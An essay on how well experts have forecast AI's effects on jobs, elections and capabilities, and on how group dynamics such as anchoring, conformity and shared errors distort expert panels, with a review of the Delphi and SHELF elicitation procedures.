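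The article gives several reasons why a job can survive even though a machine can do part of it. Employers may give the worker other tasks, or a cheaper service may attract new customers. Financial advice software, for example, may mostly reach customers who could never have afforded a human adviser. Frey and Osborne had said that they were leaving such responses out. That was reasonable for a study of what machines could do, but it makes their 47% figure a poor guide to what would happen to workers.

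The study also underestimated the technology. In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as at low risk of automation because they expected creative and social work to stay difficult for computers. They revisited this in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* in 2023, after GPT-4's release. They accepted that AI could now do many things that used to require human social intelligence, and asked whether they had underestimated how much could be automated. They also noted that they had rated fashion models as high-risk and that companies were now generating digital models, though modelling was one of the occupations that grew most.

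In the same article, just after describing how AI had surprised them once, Frey and Osborne suggested that language models might already be close to the upper bound of what they could do, since more training data and computing power would be hard to find. That was a poor forecast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that AI's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

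### First jobs since ChatGPT

Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace mainly low-paid, less educated workers. But the strongest sign of harm since 2022 is among young people starting office and technical careers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees and sort occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather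 than to assist them.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative fall. That figure, unlike the 19%, also adjusted for changes at each firm, so the two are not directly comparable. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown by 4 points.

Nobody knows how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are not estimating its causal effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Rising interest rates, which discourage hiring, are another possible cause. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a note by the same researchers, argues that rates do not explain well why hiring fell so much more for beginners. The gap has also kept growing long after rates peaked.

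The best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in early-career employment comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots in some form, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that this also held for early-career jobs. Karger and colleagues, summarising the research, note that early-career employment fell in Denmark as it did in America, but the fall was not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI.

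Other studies of the US fall on both sides:

- *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting AI cut junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by hiring more slowly.
- *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites a 12.4% decline that Tucker found for workers aged 22 to 24. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.
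- *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a US household survey that runs to September 2026. Young people in exposed jobs lost ground relative to other workers by roughly 12%, but the number of them in work barely changed.
- Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed remarkably steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's launch.

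The last result is compatible with the others, because a drop in hiring among 22-year-olds can easily disappear in figures for the whole workforce. The Danish result is harder, though still possible, to reconcile with an effect of AI. If a law firm with AI takes clients from a firm without it, the second firm might stop hiring trainees although it has never used AI, and a comparison of the two would suggest that AI is good for trainees. A firm might also stop hiring because it expects to buy AI next year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both problems as reasons why comparing adopters with non-adopters can mislead.

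Forecasts of what AI will cause are harder to score than forecasts of what will happen. If a labour economist had predicted in 2022 that young people's employment in AI-exposed occupations would fall at least 10% behind by mid-2026, payroll data would confirm the forecast, but a prediction that AI would cause a 10% fall would still be in dispute. Panel organisers should probably ask for both kinds of forecast and score only the forecasts of what will happen.

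The exposure ratings did identify occupations where young workers later fell behind, which modestly supports the idea that people can say in advance where to look for effects. They worked less well as forecasts of harm, because the same ratings applied to older workers in those occupations, who mostly did fine.

### Propaganda and the elections of 2024

In October 2021, OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a workshop on how propagandists might use language models. The 30 participants included disinformation researchers, machine learning experts and policy analysts. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published the resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, in January 2023.

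The report drew on a gathering of people who knew the field and were asked what could go wrong, which is close to what a company might do before a release. They expected propaganda to become cheaper, so that more groups could afford it. They thought propagandists might use chatbots to argue with people one at a time, and that AI-written messages would be harder to detect because they would not repeat the same text. The report concluded that language models would be useful to propagandists and would likely transform influence operations online. It did not give a probability or a date, or define what would count as a transformation.

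The first part of the forecast came true. In October 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year that tried to misuse its models, some of them for political influence, but had not seen any of them build a large, lasting audience. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some politicians, for example, had used AI to translate a speech. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply in a similar form without AI. A false story needs an audience that wants to believe it, and making the fake more convincing does not create that audience.

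These figures don't show whether the forecast was right, because fact-checkers can only count the AI content they recognise, and the workshop had expected it to be hard to recognise. If detection has become harder, we should expect a low count. Someone who believed the forecast in 2023 could therefore go on believing it after almost any election. The participants could have avoided this by naming a measure that doesn't depend on spotting AI, such as how many voters believe a particular false claim.

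Later experiments suggest that the workshop was right to take chatbots seriously. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), about 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with chatbots, and these conversations changed opinions. Tailoring arguments to the individual made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Filling the arguments with factual claims helped more, though the most persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a propagandist would first have to get voters to do that.

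The workshop's experts were fairly good at naming what could happen. Their report contains much less about how large the effects would be, and nobody seems to have asked them for a numerical estimate.

### The tournament that underestimated AI

From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers to make numerical forecasts for dates up to 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

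The institute published a review of the short-term forecasts in 2025. Four of the questions were about AI's results in mathematics, reading and general knowledge, including when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. On average, superforecasters had assigned a probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the domain experts had assigned 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

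Both groups expected progress to come later than it did, the experts by about five years and the superforecasters by about ten. This is some of the better evidence that experts know something useful about AI that good general forecasters do not, but it is not overwhelming because the four results are closely related. A person who underestimated how much AI would gain from larger models and better training would have got all four wrong. People who sign up for a tournament about existential risk may also expect unusually fast progress, in which case the experts' bias happened to make their forecasts more accurate.

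The review found no clear difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters across the tournament's questions as a whole. A company could not conclude from this that AI experts would be better at predicting how AI will affect hiring, which depends on employers' decisions, unlike an AI's performance in a mathematics competition.

The AI experts and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments and had money to gain by being convincing, but neither group persuaded the other. By the end, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The review could not settle the dispute, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions was only weakly related to how worried they were about the long term.

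The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks experts for new forecasts. This works better for a company that releases several models a year. If the panel keeps underestimating AI, the organisers can tell its members before the next release, instead of finding out three years later.

### Where the errors came from

These forecasts went wrong at different points between what a model can do and what happens to people.

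Forecasters who misjudged AI's capabilities mostly underestimated them. Frey and Osborne thought creative work was safe from automation, and the tournament's forecasters expected slower progress in mathematics than actually occurred. A company can easily reduce this error by giving the panel its test results for the new model, but the panel would still have to guess what rivals will release next year.

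Adoption is harder to forecast, and it can be slower or faster than people expect. Frey and Osborne expected transport workers to be among the first that computers replaced. Ten years later, they wrote that companies were using driverless vehicles mostly in controlled places such as mines and harbours. Chatbots, by contrast, spread through Danish offices within two years. Machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of why companies buy new technology, so a panel needs someone who has that knowledge.

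Even quick adoption may change little, because people adapt. The Danish employers gave their staff new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. The OECD found that the number of workers with little education fell roughly in line with demand for them, so their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups. A labour economist could have warned in 2013 that such adjustments tend to happen, though not necessarily how much they would limit the harm.

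The last kind of error is to worry about the wrong harm. Debate about the 47% was mostly about whole occupations disappearing. If AI caused the recent gap, those occupations have survived but become harder to enter. A count of fake videos would not capture any harm from chatbots that change people's opinions in private conversations. More precise probabilities would not correct this kind of error, because they would still be probabilities of the wrong harm.

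Errors can also cancel out. In a hypothetical example, a panel predicts that AI can do 20% of the work in an occupation and that employers will use it for half of that, so AI takes over 10% of the work. In fact AI can do 50% of the work, but employers use it for only a fifth of that, so the share is still 10% and the forecast looks accurate despite both errors. If employers then start using AI for half of what it can do, the share rises to 25%, and the company could not have foreseen this from the panel's record.

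### Warnings that prevent what they predict

When a predicted harm doesn't happen, the forecaster can always say that the warning prevented it, and sometimes this is true. If an epidemiologist predicts 100,000 deaths, and 20,000 people die after the government closes schools, the forecast may have been quite good. Scoring it as a failure would discourage experts from warning about harms that people can still prevent.

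The defence that a warning led people to prevent the harm only covers forecasts that were too high. It doesn't apply to the forecasts that AI would take until 2035 to win a gold medal or that journalists were safe. It also requires evidence that somebody acted on the warning, and in the case of Frey and Osborne there is no obvious example. Employment grew in all 21 countries in the OECD's study, and OECD figures show that it grew more in those that had faced a higher risk of automation. For the warning to explain this, governments or employers would have had to protect jobs in nearly all of those countries, on a scale that people would presumably have noticed.

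The case that warnings prevented harm is stronger for elections. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI banned political campaigning with its tools, and in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an agreement to fight deceptive AI content about elections. Some of this may have helped. But propagandists could also download models whose makers can't control how people use them. If company safeguards were what prevented a flood of effective propaganda, much of it should have come from those models instead. Kapoor and Narayanan's findings suggest a simpler explanation, that propagandists already had cheap ways to mislead people and gained little from a new one.

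Researchers can test the defence that a warning prevented the predicted harm by comparing places where people acted on the warning with places where they did not. For instance, a company could introduce a safeguard against emotional dependence in some countries a few months before others and see whether heavy use of its chatbot grows more slowly there. This works less well if the effects spread to the places used for comparison. A rule against political deepfakes in one country may also protect its neighbours, because platforms often find it easier to apply one rule everywhere.

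Experts can make their forecasts easier to test by giving two in advance, one for what happens if nobody acts and one for what happens if somebody takes a particular step. Suppose a psychiatrist says that 4% of a chatbot's users will become dependent on it within two years if the company does nothing, and 2% if it limits late-night use. If the figure turns out to be 2%, the psychiatrist can fairly claim to have been right if the company set the limit, but was wrong if it did nothing. An expert who gave only the 4% forecast and first mentions the company's safeguards two years later is making an excuse.

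Warnings can also help cause what they predict. An employer who reads that AI will soon do the work of junior analysts may stop hiring them before the software can do that work. Students may avoid the field for the same reason. In employment figures, either would look like an early effect of AI, making the forecaster seem right about the technology. Researchers could check by asking employers who cut junior hiring whether AI was already doing the work or whether they only expected it to.

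## How groups distort expert judgment

A company that has chosen its experts has to decide whether to let them talk to each other. An economist, a psychiatrist and a former call-centre manager can combine what they know by talking until they agree, but people in groups also change their estimates for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Keeping the experts apart prevents this, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all started with.

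### The first number in the room

Suppose a panel has to estimate what share of customer-service jobs will disappear within two years, and the chair begins by mentioning 30%. The other members' estimates will probably be closer to 30% than they would have been otherwise. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it happens even when the number is obviously irrelevant.

In the classic experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations' members, then estimated the percentage themselves. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* reports a median estimate of 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. Many later experiments found the same effect. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*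 cites a pooled analysis of 2,131 results, with an average effect of 0.876 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who has seen a high number gives a higher estimate than about 81% of the comparison group.

Groups don't automatically correct for anchoring. *The anchoring-bias in groups* reports three studies in which anchors influenced cooperative groups. The effect was weaker when groups had to explain how they reached their decision, or when their members were competing.

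A figure that the chair mentions may come from a real study, and if so, the other experts should give it some weight. But everyone shifts their estimates in the same direction, and nobody can easily tell how much of the shift was justified.

### Who does the talking

People also defer to whoever seems senior or confident, and to the majority. In Asch's 1951 conformity experiment, people gave an obviously false answer after hearing everyone else give it. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes a later version in which anonymity reduced conformity but did not eliminate it.

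Becker also measured how much one dominant person can affect a group's accuracy. Participants recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to, and revised their answers twice. In 13 networks of 40 people, one randomly chosen member had far more connections than anyone else. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first estimate pulled towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled away. The central person had no title and made no arguments, and the others didn't know this person was central.

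In an open discussion, talkative people can take over this central position. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, put 4,000 people into groups of 20 and had half the groups discuss a question in a chatroom for three minutes. Discussion was more likely to improve a group's average if its most talkative member had started on the same side of that average as the true answer. But talkative members were hardly more accurate than quiet ones, with a correlation of 0.05 between talkativeness and accuracy.

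Whether a dominant member helps therefore depends on where the estimates start. If five experts expect job losses of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 16%, their average is 6%. If the true figure is 4%, four of the five are below the average, as the truth is, so whoever dominates will probably pull the average toward the truth. If the true figure is 10%, only the expert who said 16% is above the average, and the others will probably persuade that expert to go lower, which moves the average further from the truth. In the chatrooms, discussion improved the average in 69% of groups where most members were on the same side of it as the truth, and in 40% of groups where most were not.

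The organisers can't know beforehand which case they are in. But a new harm that only one specialist has noticed would look like the second case, so a panel meant to give early warnings has a particular reason to worry about domination.

These participants were anonymous strangers, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about deference to a famous professor. Becker and colleagues suggest that status could have a stronger effect than talkativeness. Status would be a poor reason to change a forecast, since Burgman and colleagues found that experts' reputations had little to do with their accuracy. Confidence isn't a safe guide either, because *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites research in which seeing how confident others were led people to change their predictions for the worse.

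### What only one member knows

Companies invite experts from different fields because each knows something the others don't. But groups spend much of their time discussing what everyone already knows.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every member read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

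In other groups, each member read about all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones, and each had a different two. The four members together still had all the facts, and the organisers had warned them that their information might differ. Only seven of these 38 groups (18%) chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

Chance is part of the explanation. Suppose each member of a four-person panel has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. In a panel of ten, a fact that everyone knows has a 97% chance of coming up, but a fact that only one expert knows still has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus also argue that people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

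Later research points the same way:

- *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 such studies, which found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split up.
- Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, describe an experiment that paid people for choosing the best candidate. The groups still chose it less often than they would have by guessing.
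- In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts that everyone had, but only the amount of discussion of the other facts affected the quality of their decisions.

On a release panel, the former call-centre manager may be the only member who knows how quickly staff leave, and so how fast a centre can shrink without dismissing anyone. If the other nine members have read the same studies of AI and jobs, the panel will probably spend the meeting discussing those studies. Experts may, however, defend their own knowledge better than students defend a few facts they have just read. The experimenters also split up the facts specifically to mislead the groups, whereas in an ordinary meeting the facts everyone knows will often support the right conclusion.

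### Growing more extreme together

After a discussion, a group often holds a more extreme version of the view it already leaned towards. Psychologists call this group polarisation. It is different from political polarisation, in which people split into opposing camps.

Discussion also strengthened the majority's opinion among the students choosing a president. Among those who had read all the facts, support for candidate A rose from 67% before the discussion to 85% after it. In the groups where the organisers had split up the facts to make candidate B look best, support for B rose from 61% to 75%, even though B was the wrong choice.

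It can be reasonable for experts to hold more extreme views after a discussion. Suppose three experts all know the same four reasons to expect job losses and the same four reasons not to, and each also knows a different fifth reason to expect losses. Each starts with five reasons to expect losses and four not to. Once they have shared everything, each has seven reasons to expect losses and four not to, and they should all be more worried than before. The shift is a mistake when they count the same argument several times, or when nobody brings up the arguments on the other side.

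*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports polarisation in a crowd of 5,180 people at a public event. Participants wrote down answers to questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on an answer, after which everyone could revise their own. Answers moved closer together within each group, but the groups' averages moved further apart. Two similar panels could therefore disagree more after their meetings than before, and a company that ran only one panel would not be able to detect this.

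### Twenty experts with the same blind spot

A company can avoid all of these problems by collecting private estimates and averaging them. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the experts share because they had the same training or because the company chose them in the same way.

Suppose AI will eliminate 6% of customer-service jobs. Five economists all expect firms to adopt it slowly because firms were slow to adopt earlier office technology, and this makes each forecast two percentage points too low. Their individual errors add another −3, −1, 0, +1 and +3 points, so they forecast 1%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 7%. The average is 4%, because the individual errors cancel out and the shared error remains. Adding fifteen more economists with the same training would not bring the average any closer to 6%.

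Private errors rarely cancel so neatly, but they shrink as the panel grows. If σ is the typical size of one expert's error and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the typical error of an average of *n* experts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

The second term under the root shrinks as *n* grows, but the first does not. If one expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, these are the typical errors of a panel's average:

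| Correlation between errors | Panel of 5 | Panel of 20 | Unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

If the experts' errors are independent, expanding the panel from five to 20 halves the typical error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the same expansion reduces the typical error by less than 5%, and the 20 experts are about as accurate as 1.6 independent ones. The company would do better to spend the money on finding two or three people who think differently.

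These correlations are only illustrations, but research on real panels also finds little benefit from large ones. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that studies suggest five to 12 experts are enough for a fairly robust average. Navajas and colleagues measured the effect of errors that people share because they have talked to each other. Averaging people from different discussion groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of people from fewer groups.

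The evidence on shared training is less direct. In the COVID-19 study by Recchia and colleagues, the experts' median forecast for UK deaths was less than half the actual figure. With 140 experts, individual experts' errors should largely have cancelled out, so most of the remaining error was probably shared. A company could check whether its own panel tends to err in the same direction by asking it questions with known answers.

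### Does seeing other people's estimates help?

Instead of holding a meeting, the organisers could show each expert the others' estimates and ask for revisions. Researchers disagree about whether this makes a group more accurate.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how seeing other people's estimates affects a group's judgment. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked them to estimate facts such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates for some questions, and nothing for others. Seeing other people's estimates made the students more confident and their answers much more alike, but it didn't make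 the group's combined answer significantly more accurate.

Suppose the five economists see each other's forecasts and revise them to 3%, 4%, 4%, 4% and 5%. The average is still 4%, but the range no longer includes the true figure of 6%, as it did when the forecasts ran from 1% to 7%. Whoever decides on the release would see five experts who nearly agree, and might reasonably but wrongly take that as a sign that they are right.

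The individual economists have improved, however. For any group,

(average − truth)² = average squared individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Before the revision this is 4 = 8 − 4, and afterwards it is 4 = 4.4 − 0.4. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have become more accurate on average. Becker notes that a later analysis of the Zurich data found exactly this.

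Becker also disputes the claim that groups don't benefit. In an experiment first published with colleagues in 2017, he set up 13 networks of 40 people in which everyone had the same number of connections. The spread of estimates fell by 43%, about as much as in the networks with a dominant member, but the error of the average estimate also fell by 10%. People who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's showed no such gain as a group. Becker thinks the average improved because people with accurate first estimates changed their answers less, so the others moved towards those estimates. He argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect such an improvement.

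In the larger experiment with 4,000 people, half of the groups exchanged only numbers, and their average improved in 45% of cases, which is no better than chance. Groups improved when their accurate members were more stubborn than their inaccurate ones, and got worse in the opposite case. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on both the structure of the network and the initial estimates. Organisers who circulate numbers should therefore expect the experts to agree more, but shouldn't treat that agreement as evidence of accuracy.

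### When talking helps

Discussion works better when people exchange reasons as well as numbers. In the crowd of 5,180, averaging the agreed answers of four groups gave 49% less error than averaging the first answers of 1,400 people. Answers to questions that the groups had not discussed improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments and reasoning together.

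The number of separate discussions also matters. One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and the large advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined several groups. This suggests that a company with 20 experts should split them into four groups of five instead of holding one large discussion. That advice extrapolates from general-knowledge questions, which a good argument can often settle in a minute, to forecasts that no argument can settle, such as how many firms will buy a product that isn't on sale yet.

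In forecasting, the Good Judgment Project's teams were slightly more accurate than people working alone, and less overconfident. In studies of expert panels, Hanea and colleagues report that discussion usually improves the group's judgment, and that experts tend to keep their first estimates unless they hear a good reason to change. In one small study, three experts' joint judgment was better than their individual first estimates. Hanea and colleagues also say the field has few large experiments, so nobody knows how much discussion is best.

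The main established procedures all ask experts for private estimates before any discussion. This prevents the first or loudest speaker from influencing those estimates and lets the organisers check whether the discussion helped.

Differences in ability can help or hurt a group's judgment. In the perception task described in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, pairs of similar ability did better when they decided together, but unequal pairs did worse. In the simulations from *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions*, by contrast, discussion beat simple averaging in groups that mixed good and bad performers, but only in the long run, after members had learned whom to follow. A panel that meets once before a release won't have time to learn whom to follow on its own.

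### A panel that the company puts together

Suppose a company asks 20 experts to forecast the effects of its new voice model. It recruits them through researchers its staff already know, pays them, and has them sign confidentiality agreements. Staff then brief all 20 together and show them the model handling a series of calls.

The way the panel is recruited probably leads its members to make similar errors, a risk OpenAI partly acknowledged when it described the biases of its GPT-4 testers. The effect of shared errors can be calculated if their correlation is known, but for a panel like this the correlation is a guess.

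The effect of payment on forecasts is also a guess, since none of these experiments tested loyalty to a sponsor. An expert who hopes to be invited back may avoid a forecast that would embarrass the sponsor, even if the fee doesn't depend on the answer. If most of the panel does this, averaging won't remove the bias. A bonus for accuracy might help, but it wouldn't keep the estimates diverse, because the students in Zurich had such a bonus and their estimates still converged.

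Secrecy could make the forecasts better or worse. It stops members from checking their forecasts against fashionable opinion, but it also stops them from asking a colleague who would have spotted a mistake. Members can discuss the model only with each other and with the company's staff, which probably makes their errors more alike.

Anchoring is most likely during the briefing. If staff mention that a trial customer needed 10% fewer people, the panel's estimates will probably stay near 10%. Experimenters have measured anchoring many times, including in groups, but mostly with arbitrary numbers, so it is harder to say how much experts would overreact to a figure that is relevant but flattering. The company could roughly estimate this effect by collecting forecasts before and after the briefing.

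Stasser and Titus's results suggest that the 20 members will discuss the demonstration they all saw at the expense of what only one of them knows, though nobody seems to have tested this with a product demonstration. The demonstration also shows them what the model can do, but most of the disagreement among the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues was about how a given level of AI ability would affect jobs.

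The company could instead have some members watch the calls, others talk to the trial customer's managers, and others see the sales plans. Their errors would then probably be less alike. But this also splits the facts among the members, as Stasser and Titus did, so someone would have to make sure each member tells the others what they saw.

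## Three procedures for running an expert panel

Delphi, SHELF and IDEA are established procedures for getting numerical estimates from a group of experts. In all three, each expert first answers alone. In Delphi, the experts then see each other's answers anonymously. In SHELF, they meet to agree on one answer. In IDEA, they talk and then answer alone again.

A company could skip these procedures and simply ask a few experts what they think. Drug companies often do something similar when they want Britain's National Health Service to pay for a new treatment. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, the body that assesses such treatments. Of these, 23 used expert opinion, for 173 figures in total, but only four gave specific details of how the company had obtained it.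 Readers of the others could not tell how many doctors a company had asked, or whether it had picked those most enthusiastic about the treatment. Readers would have the same doubts about an AI company that forecast the effects of its own product this way.

### How Delphi works

In a Delphi study, each expert fills in a questionnaire alone and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymised summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may then revise their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the experts agree closely enough.

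Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to a famous colleague, and written comments give quiet experts as much space as talkative ones. But the summary shows everyone where the middle of the group is, which can pull their forecasts toward it.

According to Soares and colleagues, Delphi organisers have used "consensus" to mean anything from 51% to 80% agreement, so nearly half of a panel that "reached consensus" may have disagreed.

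*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. Sharing reasons probably matters more than sharing numbers, which alone does not reliably make groups more accurate. Delphi's weakness is that experts can't easily question each other's reasons. If an economist writes that firms will be slow to adopt a model, a former call-centre manager may have to wait a month to object.

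### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used Delphi to compare 24 AI risks, including discrimination, unemployment and new weapons. The study, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they had expertise in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret.

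For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this first assuming that companies and governments carry on as usual, and again assuming that those companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. In later rounds, the experts saw each other's comments and charts of the panel's answers.

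Assuming everyone carries on as usual, the panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and concentration of power at 18.0%. Assuming pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment at 11%.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage such as a global collapse of democracy, so a 10% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach the threshold for a catastrophe even if society were flourishing.

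Participants also interpreted the definition differently. One put the financial threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and thought AI scams had already passed it. Someone who pictured a single $100 billion disaster would have given a much lower probability. Another participant asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. A third asked where to put losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which fell between two levels. Delphi helped reveal these problems, but the averages probably still combine answers to somewhat different questions.

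The risks also overlap, so it would be a mistake to combine them as if they were independent. A single attack with an AI-designed weapon, for example, could count under several headings. Treating eighteen 10% risks as independent would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

### What the panel's answers can tell a company

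Saeri and colleagues report no calibration questions, so readers can't tell how well calibrated the panel is. They describe the probabilities as summaries of what experts believe and note that their experts were not forecasters with a record of accuracy. The headline of MIT's web summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful. It makes the estimates sound like measurements by stating that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

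Readers also can't tell how many members were economists or other social scientists, because the published breakdown covers region, type of employer, gender and which risks people said they knew about, but not academic field. Sixty-six members claimed expertise in inequality and the quality of employment, and 111 in overreliance on AI. To qualify, though, people needed two years in a relevant role, such as AI policy or safety, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. An economist who had studied hiring for thirty years without writing about AI might have been turned away. The 11% figure for inequality and unemployment is therefore better evidence of the views of AI risk specialists than of those of labour economists.

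The scale may also have suited sudden disasters better than diffuse harms. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but only twentieth by severity. Only experts who knew the subject well rated its severity, so the gap may be because they worry about it less. But Saeri and colleagues also suggest that their thresholds were easier to imagine for security risks than for gradual social changes. Loneliness, for example, is hard to compare with a million deaths.

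The panel agreed more about who was at risk than about how likely catastrophes were. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, the organisers counted a rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the middle answer. Experts reached consensus in 81% of the cases in which they considered a group extremely vulnerable, but in only 14% of those in which they considered it moderately vulnerable. The organisers did not look for consensus on severity and reported averages. A company should want to know how widely its experts' answers vary, because an average of 20% could come from a panel in which everyone says 20% or from one in which half say 2% and half say 38%.

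Answers that barely change between rounds aren't necessarily right. In this study, the questionnaire filled in people's previous answers to save them effort, so they may have left an answer unchanged because they believed it or because they wanted to finish quickly. Fifty-eight people also left before the end. If those who disagreed with the majority were more likely to leave, the panel would have looked more united without anybody changing their mind.

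### SHELF and the impartial observer

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, uses a smaller group of experts who talk to each other. The organisers first prepare the experts. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of two joint replacements for elbow injuries, they gave the experts a briefing on how elicitation works, access to online training, and a summary of the published evidence.

Each expert then privately works out a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think different values are. They can do this by placing 20 counters, each representing a 5% probability, in columns marked "0–2%", "2–4%" and so on. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's distributions, asks people with very different answers to explain their reasoning, and helps the group agree on a single distribution.

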